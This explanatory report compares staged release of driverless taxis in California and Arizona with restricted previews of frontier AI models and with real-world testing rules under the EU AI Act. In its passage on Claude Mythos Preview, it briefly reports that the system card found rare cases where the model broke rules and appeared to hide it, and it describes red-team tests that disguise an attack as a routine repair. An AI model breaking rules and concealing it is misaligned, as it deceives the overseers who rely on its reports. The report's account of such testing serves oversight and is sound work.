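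The DMV's 2026 rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The CPUC opened its own review of driverless-car regulation in August 2025.

Cities have much less power. A company must tell local authorities where and when its cars will operate, but doesn't need their consent. In August 2023, San Francisco officials objected to letting Cruise (owned by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. Fire officials complained that the cars had got in the way of emergency crews. The CPUC approved the expansion anyway, by three votes to one.

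### The suspension of Cruise

About a week after that vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The 2026 rules spell out the DMV's power to order such a cut.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

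Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the representatives showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not mention the attempt to pull over. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting.

A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but had not described the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to deceive anyone. Even on this more favourable account, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and didn't make sure that the DMV did too.

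On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, both grounds for suspension under the rules then in force. Cruise kept its permit for testing with drivers. The same day, the CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars.

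Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These payments were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing its permits mattered far more. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

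The case showed that the DMV depends on companies for evidence, because the company owns the cameras and usually holds the best record of a crash. The 2026 rules require cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. That wouldn't necessarily have captured the dragging, because it happened after the impact. But the DMV can demand other footage and information, and can suspend a company that doesn't respond.

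### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled thousands of vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after updating its software.

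It happened again in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway from 11 November. It said the company's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", the condition for restricting a permit immediately. It also noted that the cars had again entered construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to both the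 deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. If it had applied only to the deployment permit, Waymo could have kept sending empty cars onto the freeways as tests.

The DMV acted before anyone was injured, and it stopped Waymo's taxi service on only one type of road, freeways. The taxis kept running on city streets, where the company was providing more than half a million trips a week across all its markets. Waymo could also keep testing on freeways with trained staff in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In effect, the DMV returned Waymo's freeway driving to the first stage of testing and left the rest of its service deployed.

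California's order had no legal force elsewhere, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in the other areas where it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Police officers also direct traffic by hand on ordinary streets, so keeping the cars off freeways doesn't fully solve the second problem. The DMV can suspend the affected cars because of an open recall, but doesn't have to.

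To get back on the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not publicly said how many construction zones the cars must handle correctly, or how many mistakes it would accept. The lack of a public standard matters more the second time, because Waymo's earlier fix had seemed good enough for the cars to return in July. By early December, there was no public sign that the DMV had lifted the restriction.

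## Early riders and AI previews: stages chosen by the developer

Waymo began carrying members of the public in Arizona, which required far fewer permits than California. It picked the first passengers itself and decided when to admit more, much as AI companies now do with previews of new models.

### Waymo's early riders

In April 2017, Waymo invited people in Phoenix and nearby towns such as Chandler and Tempe to apply for its early-rider programme. Fortune (2017) reported that a handful of families had already been using the cars for two months. Waymo (2017) said it would accept hundreds of people and let them ride at any time, across an area about twice the size of San Francisco. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo offers free rides in Arizona* (2017), the company chose applicants by the kinds of trips they wanted to make and their commitment to using the cars as their main transport.

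This was a sensible way to choose people for a small trial, because someone who commutes in a self-driving car every day will run into more of its problems than someone who takes one ride. In return for the free rides, people gave Waymo feedback and signed non-disclosure agreements, so the public heard about the programme mostly from Waymo. Tech.co's *Google's Waymo Offers Phoenix Residents a Chance to Try Self-Driving Car* reports that a test driver sat at the wheel in the first stage.

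A year later the programme had more than 400 riders, and Waymo (2018) described what it was learning from them. Riders didn't want to carry groceries a block in the Arizona heat, so engineers worked on getting the cars closer to the right exit. Riders also wanted to know how to play their own music and recover sunglasses they had left behind, so Waymo built ways to reach its staff from the car or the app. Such feedback helps a company design a taxi service but reveals little about how often its cars will hit someone. Waymo relied for that on the driving records of its whole test fleet, which by then was covering more than 24,000 miles a day across the United States.

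Waymo took the safety driver out gradually. In late 2017 it began running some cars around Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat, at first carrying only its own employees. In December 2018 it started a paid service, Waymo One, for several hundred of the early riders, with a safety driver in the car. In 2019 some early riders began getting cars without a safety driver. According to Waymo (2020), these trips made up 5–10% of its rides in 2020, and the passengers were still under non-disclosure agreements.

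On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to all existing Waymo One members, who could bring friends and talk about it publicly. Over the following weeks, it let other people in through its app and worked through a long waiting list until anyone could download the app and ride. The process had taken three and a half years.

Three weeks after the opening, Waymo published its safety record in the Phoenix area. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them by September 2020. It counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of them only in simulations of what the car would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Waymo disclosed far more than most of its competitors did, but too late for anyone outside the company to question the decision to open.

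### The same steps in other cities

Waymo followed a similar sequence in San Francisco. Employees rode first, and in August 2021 the company added selected "Trusted Testers", who rode with a safety driver and signed non-disclosure agreements. Employees began riding without a safety driver in March 2022, and members of the public followed late that year. In June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list, which nearly 300,000 people had joined. It has since moved much faster in new cities. In Miami it removed the safety driver in November 2025 and began inviting people from its waiting list two months later.

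In California, Waymo needed state permits to test its cars, to remove the safety driver and to carry members of the public. Arizona required none of these. From March 2018, a company there had to send the state a written statement before removing the driver. The statement had to confirm, among other things, that the car could stop safely if its system failed. To charge fares in Arizona, Waymo needed the same ordinary kind of permit that Uber and Lyft held.

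Arizona could still stop a company. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the fatal crash of March 2018. But nobody in the state government had to examine Uber's evidence before the cars went onto the road.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release of AI models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI published only the smallest version of its text-writing model, GPT-2. It feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions over the following months and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

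Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff first. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests on the model, Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. It had never done such a review before. Employees got an early version on 24 February 2026, and tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

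Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not release the model to the general public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. Many had already been using the model for several weeks.

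Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave defenders a head start because attackers could use the same skills and other companies would soon have similar models. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. It said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

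On 22 May, Anthropic published early results in a post also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious, and Anthropic checked the rest. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated, or nearly so. But the volunteers who maintain much of this software couldn't keep up. They had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

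The expansion on 2 June brought the total to about 200 organisations. The added organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic said in its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it still considered existing safeguards too weak for general release.

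Anthropic released the model in two forms. It opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone later that month. It gave the other form, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The company has done the same with later versions. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

Waymo's stages led to everyone getting the same driverless taxi, while Anthropic's led to a lasting division between the public and vetted users. That division makes sense for a product whose danger depends heavily on who uses it. Pharmacies similarly sell some drugs over the counter and others only by prescription.

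### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and first gave it to selected cybersecurity teams. It planned to widen access through its Fairwind programme, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, hospitals and banks (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Applicants go through a background check. Members must log how they use the model, can't share their access, and may let only their internal security teams use it.

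Google said it would release Gemini 4 Carbon more widely "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback and improving its guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Thirteen days might have been enough if the guardrails were nearly finished in October. Alternatively, the preview may have been mainly a head start for defenders, the reason Google gave for restricting a smaller cybersecurity model in July (Quartz, 2026).

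Developers don't always choose to limit a release: OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

### The previews as stages

| | Waymo in Phoenix | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | Waymo, from local applicants | Anthropic, from organisations with important software | Google, from security teams |
| What the company looked for | How people use the service; how the cars drive | Flaws in software; how to get them fixed | Feedback; weaknesses in guardrails |
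| Published pass mark | None | None | None |
| Who decided to widen access | Waymo | Anthropic | Google |
| Time from first outside users to general access | About three and a half years | A few months, for a successor with safeguards | 13 days |

All three companies chose users who suited their immediate purpose. Waymo's riders lived in sunny suburbs with wide, straight roads, so Waymo learned little from their trips about how its cars would handle fog and steep hills, and had to test again in San Francisco. Anthropic picked organisations that had a lot to lose from a cyberattack. They were well placed to show how useful the model was to defenders, but had little reason to try to misuse it.

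Anthropic's decision on general release depended on safeguards it was developing separately, so the results it published didn't bear directly on whether to release the model. The model found ten thousand flaws in six weeks, which shows that it is very good at finding flaws and would therefore be dangerous in the wrong hands. Finding twice as many would have strengthened the case for restricting it. In a Phase III trial, by contrast, the endpoint is meant to settle whether the drug should go on sale.

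The June decision is hard to judge because Anthropic wanted its safeguards to be "highly robust" but had not said how often an attacker could get past them before they stopped counting as robust. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved greatly during June or the company became willing to accept more risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management.

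Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups for testing, including government organisations, and used their findings in its risk assessment. This provided better evidence than Anthropic would have had alone, but the testers could not block the release. According to Google (2026), its internal Launch Review forum approves new models.

Anthropic published more about its preview than a company normally would about a product it wasn't selling to the public. The system card is more than 240 pages long and includes embarrassing findings, such as rare cases where the model broke rules and appeared to hide it. But the company decided what to include. It had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, and outsiders had to trust that it wasn't withholding anything else.

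None of the companies announced in advance what result would make it end its programme. They all had ways to respond to a failure, such as putting a driver back in the car or cutting off a user, but they were free to decide, after seeing the problem, whether it was bad enough to act on.

### Why developers might be right to decide

The developers have a good case for keeping this freedom, largely because of speed. Anthropic announced its programme six weeks after employees got the first version of Mythos Preview. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If a public agency had spent three of those months agreeing on a trial plan, defenders would have lost a large part of their head start. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because a competitor's completed research doesn't usually make a disease more dangerous.

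Developers also know their models better than anyone else. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's standard tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of employees who used the model. An agency would struggle to make that kind of judgment from a written application, and it might also have been looking for the wrong danger.

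A company that sets its own release stages can change them as it learns. Once Anthropic saw that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, it began shifting its help towards checking and fixing them. Waymo's engineers could respond to complaints about pickup points without getting a new protocol approved. Under a fixed trial plan, both companies might have spent months studying questions that no longer mattered.

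### Why their discretion is weak protection

But the company making the decision loses money by waiting. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Google announced Carbon, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 59 points on its index of model intelligence, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With competitors that close, a developer that keeps its best model in preview for six months may be overtaken before the model comes out. Drug companies face competition too, but they can't get ahead by skipping Phase III.

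Anthropic resisted this pressure in April, when it held back the most capable model it had ever trained. A developer's discretion can therefore produce caution, but in this case the caution depended on who was running one company. Anthropic itself warned that other developers might release equally capable models without safeguards. In the system card, it described as "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger industry-wide safety measures. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like this one.

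### What the safety frameworks promise

The largest developers have written safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. Earlier versions sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. Under the third version, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed certain capability thresholds, but the policy puts more weight on the company's overall assessment of risk. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, and if it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the latest report. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

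Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from this policy. Under the policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It dealt with cybersecurity, the main reason for the restriction, in a separate section. Anthropic arguably went further than its rules required, which also means that the rules apparently would not have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone.

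OpenAI and Google have made promises that sound closer to conditions for release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "high" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. An internal group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether they are good enough. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, and an internal body must find it adequate before general release.

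These promises now have some legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require a preview before general release, and a developer that runs one doesn't have to publish what it learned.

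## Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a company needs a public authority's permission to test a high-risk AI system on real people before selling it, while the developer of a preview needs no permission. However, the EU trial is optional, whereas California requires driverless-car companies to go through its testing permits in order.

The AI Act uses two lists to identify high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets into a university. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that performs a safety function in a product under those laws can also be high-risk. Section A covers laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, among others, and Section B includes those on cars, trains and aircraft.

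### Why the research exemption doesn't cover these tests

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the AI system or model goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore test an unreleased hiring tool on ten-year-old job applications without asking the AI authorities, though it must still obey other laws, such as those on personal data. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as ranking this week's applications, probably because a bad ranking could then keep someone from getting a job.

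The EU AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system conforms to the Act (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

The definition also gives companies some legal protection. Supplying a system to a customer for the first time normally counts as placing it on the market, even if the customer pays nothing. A real-world test doesn't count as this if the company meets every condition in Article 60, or runs the test in a supervised programme under Article 57. A company that breaks a condition may therefore have put its system on the market without the required checks.

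### Getting permission

The company first writes a testing plan covering the test's aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the test will happen. Article 60 doesn't require a pass mark or limit the number of people in the test. The authority can presumably object to a plan that is vague about what would count as failure, but the Act leaves the plan's details to further rules from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

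The authority has to approve both the test and the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat them as approved, but only in countries whose law allows approval by silence. Elsewhere, the company has to wait for authorisation. The 2026 amendments did not change this rule, as the comparison of the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. Where silence counts as approval, as it does in the FDA's 30-day wait before a first human trial, a dangerous test could go ahead because an overworked official didn't read the file in time.

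The company must also register the test and get an EU-wide identification number. Tests of police, migration and border-control systems go into a secure, non-public section of the EU database, and tests of critical-infrastructure systems follow a separate procedure. Under Article 71(4), the public can see the other entries only if the company agrees, so outsiders may not know a test is taking place.

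A company based outside the EU needs a legal representative there. It can send test data abroad only with the safeguards that EU law requires.

The test can last as long as it needs to, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why, and Article 60 doesn't require the authority to approve the extension. Six months is enough to find out whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, but probably too short to find out whether the people it recommends do their jobs well.

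### Protecting the people in the test

Under Article 61, the company must get informed consent from participants, much as researchers do in a drug trial. It must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted. Each participant gets a dated copy of the consent.

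The exception is law enforcement, where a test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, for example because a suspect would behave differently. But neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

Article 60 also requires "appropriate" protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but does not define the term. Qualified staff must oversee the test. If another organisation is using the system, such as an employer trying out a hiring tool, it must sign an agreement with the company about who is responsible for what.

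The predictions, recommendations and decisions of a system being tested must be reversible. Drug trials can't offer this useful protection, because a dose can't be undone once someone has taken it. The requirement also limits what companies can test. An employer can easily ignore a ranking of applicants, but reversing a rejection is much harder once somebody else has the job.

The company must report serious incidents to the authority. These include deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool can cause one without physically hurting anyone. The company must fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until it does, or end the test and recall the system. It remains liable for any damage.

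The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections. If it learns of a serious incident, or has other grounds to think the company isn't meeting the conditions, it can order changes or suspend or end the test. It must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision. Article 60 doesn't require a control group, an independent monitoring board or stopping rules agreed in advance, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on the test plan.

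### Sandboxes

A company that wants more help can apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops or tests a system under an authority's guidance. Article 57 requires the company and the authority to agree on a plan, which can include real-world testing. Under Article 58, authorities should answer applications within three months, and small companies normally take part free of charge.

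At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes a report on what happened and what the company learned. The officials and outside assessors who later check the system must take the report "positively into account". A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox, though anyone it harms can still sue.

Sandboxes relax some of the other rules. Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing a system that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. Article 76 lets authorities waive Article 60's six-month limit and its specific condition on vulnerable people. The authority must still agree on suitable safeguards, and can suspend the testing if the company can't effectively reduce a significant risk.

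### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), complying with the Act had been harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for checking AI systems were late.

Article 60 previously covered only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers the products in Section A of Annex I, so a company can use it to test AI in a lift or a medical device. Other laws on testing those products still apply, including the rules on clinical studies of medical devices.

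The amendments also added Article 60a for the products in Section B, such as cars. It lets each EU country decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. A country that allows them must adopt its own framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and the article doesn't treat the authority's silence as agreement.

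Article 60a carries over most of Article 60's conditions but sensibly omits the requirement that outputs be reversible, since braking can't be undone. It keeps the consent requirement, which is harder to apply on a public road. The Act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

The amendments gave countries another year to set up national sandboxes. They also allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It would cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group of companies. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission originally proposed that the AI Office set up this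 sandbox from 2028. The final law gives no date and doesn't require the AI Office to create one.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Real-world testing under Articles 60 and 60a | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
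| Requirements for high-risk AI in Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms that the new testing provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. It isn't clear whether any company has run a test under them yet. The provisions are four months old, a single test can last longer than that, and most registrations are not public.

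The AI Act's dates also give companies little reason to test first, since testing can for now bring more requirements than going straight to market. A company that tests a hiring tool today has to follow Article 60, while one that sells the tool without testing it doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027. If the tool is on the market before then, those requirements apply only if its design later changes significantly, though tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

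### A test that companies can skip

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a company will need to complete a conformity assessment before it can sell a high-risk system. The company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. It can use a real-world test as evidence, but it can use laboratory tests and documents instead.

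For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the company does the assessment itself. Outside assessors are involved in assessing some biometric systems and many Annex I products.

The authority's main decision comes at the start of the test. It can refuse to let a company try a hiring tool on 1,000 applicants, and it can stop the trial partway through. But when the trial ends, the company only has to notify the authority of the final outcomes. It doesn't need the authority to agree that the results justify selling the tool. The FDA can also stop a drug trial, but after the trial it decides whether the company can sell the drug.

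Bad test results could have legal consequences. A company that saw its tool discriminate in testing would struggle to justify declaring that the tool met the Act's requirements, and the authority could investigate once the tool was on sale. However, the company would first decide whether the tool complied, and the authority would then have to catch any mistake.

There is a reasonable case for making the test optional, because Annex III covers many kinds of software, much of it made by small companies, and a compulsory trial for every exam-marking program would be expensive. Testing on old data can also reveal some problems without putting anyone at risk. But it can't show how recruiters will behave when they see the software's score next to an applicant's name, so a company that skips the trial may miss problems caused by people relying on its tool.

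### What general-purpose models face instead

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

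Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. Article 55 does not require a trial with a limited number of users.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show the Commission that they comply, and others have to do so in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must write a safety framework, identify the ways its model could cause serious harm, and estimate how likely and severe each would be. It can release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

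The signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must define measurable levels, justify them and leave a safety margin. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release, though it doesn't have to wait for the office to agree. These requirements are more demanding than a promise in a company blog post, because officials can compare the company's decision with its own written criteria.

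The Code mentions staged release. Its example, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, is to give registered users access through an API first and widen access after successful monitoring. The Code lists this among the safeguards that companies must consider, so a company can decide that its model doesn't need it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about new models, evaluate them and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For models on the market before August 2025, these powers start in August 2027. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also consulted on draft rules for evaluating models and choosing independent experts to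 help.

The prospect of a recall should make companies more careful before release. But these powers differ from approval regulation, because a company can release a model without the Commission's permission.

### A hiring tool with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain in Ireland agrees to try it on 1,000 applicants over three months.

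The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Having a supermarket manager make the final decision wouldn't change this. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. Some minor tasks are exempt, but a tool that ranks people is unlikely to qualify.

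The company sends its plan to the Irish authority, registers the test, and then asks each applicant for consent. Applicants who want a job may feel they can't refuse, so the supermarket needs to offer them an ordinary human review that is just as good. If 300 people choose the human review, the company has to consider whether the remaining 700 are typical. People who expect software to treat them unfairly may be more likely to refuse, and they could be the ones the test most needs to include.

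The supermarket could keep decisions reversible by having a manager check every rejection before the job is filled. Suppose these checks show after a month that the software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, most of whom are mothers returning to work. This could break equality law and therefore count as a serious incident. The company would have to report it and either fix the software or suspend the trial.

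If the company fixes the software and the last two months go well, it has useful evidence for its conformity assessment. The authority can end the trial if those months go badly, but Article 60 does not automatically bar the company from selling a later version.

If the company instead called the project a free pilot and ignored Article 60, it would probably still be placing the tool on the market, because the supermarket would be using it to fill real jobs. From December 2027, the company would have to complete a conformity assessment before doing that.

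### A chatbot with 1,000 users

Now suppose a developer gives 1,000 people in the EU early access to a general chatbot, built on a new frontier model.

The developer doesn't intend the chatbot for hiring or any other use in Annex III, so it isn't a high-risk system and Article 60 doesn't apply. The developer doesn't need a testing plan or approval, has no time limit, and doesn't have to get users' informed consent under Article 61. The developer does have to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. If a recruiter sets up the chatbot to rank applicants, the recruiter's firm may take on the legal duties of a company that makes a hiring tool.

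The rules for the underlying model depend on whether the developer has placed it on the market. The Act defines this as first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and sets no minimum number of users. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists several ways to do it, including through an API, a cloud service or an app, and by using the model internally for work essential to a product or service for other people. On this reading, the preview would probably count as placing the model on the market, and the developer would have to meet its systemic-risk duties before admitting the first of the 1,000 users.

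The developer could reply that Article 2(8) exempts it because it is still testing the model. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as only temporary tests of whether a system conforms to the Act. A preview meant to find out what customers like might not qualify. It could still count as placing the model on the market, which would end the research exemption. A free trial for ten university researchers would be easier to defend as research than early access for 1,000 potential customers, but the Act doesn't specify a cutoff between them.

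Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem. In April 2026, the law firm CMS suggested in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption if it needed to, because the programme was unlikely to count as real-world testing. This reading of the definition is plausible, but Anthropic's partners were using the model to find flaws in software that millions of people rely on, which is hard to describe as research confined to the laboratory. It was also unclear how far the Act applied to a model that Anthropic had given mainly to American companies.

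Whether the AI Act applies to a preview affects whether EU officials can examine the model during it. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had spent weeks trying and failing to get access to Mythos. By mid-June, Anthropic had given access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The Commission couldn't yet use its enforcement powers. It can now, but a developer could still argue that those powers don't apply if it keeps its preview outside the EU or persuades the Commission that the preview is only research.

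The planned EU sandbox might eventually offer a clearer route for chatbots. A developer could agree on a plan with the AI Office, try the chatbot on 1,000 people and get a report at the end. But the AI Office would have to create the sandbox, and using it would be voluntary. The sandbox would cover the chatbot as an AI system, but the separate duties for the underlying model would still apply.

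## How the US government came to restrict model releases in 2026

Until June 2026, American developers could preview a new general-purpose model without an official's permission, as developers in the EU still can. That month, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of three of its models. No law required either company to get approval before a release.

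### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access to models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reported that CAISI had done 40 pre-release evaluations.

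A capability evaluation measures what a model could help a dangerous person do. Testers might give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and write code to exploit it. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the version the public will use. Testers might, for example, disguise an attack as a routine repair.

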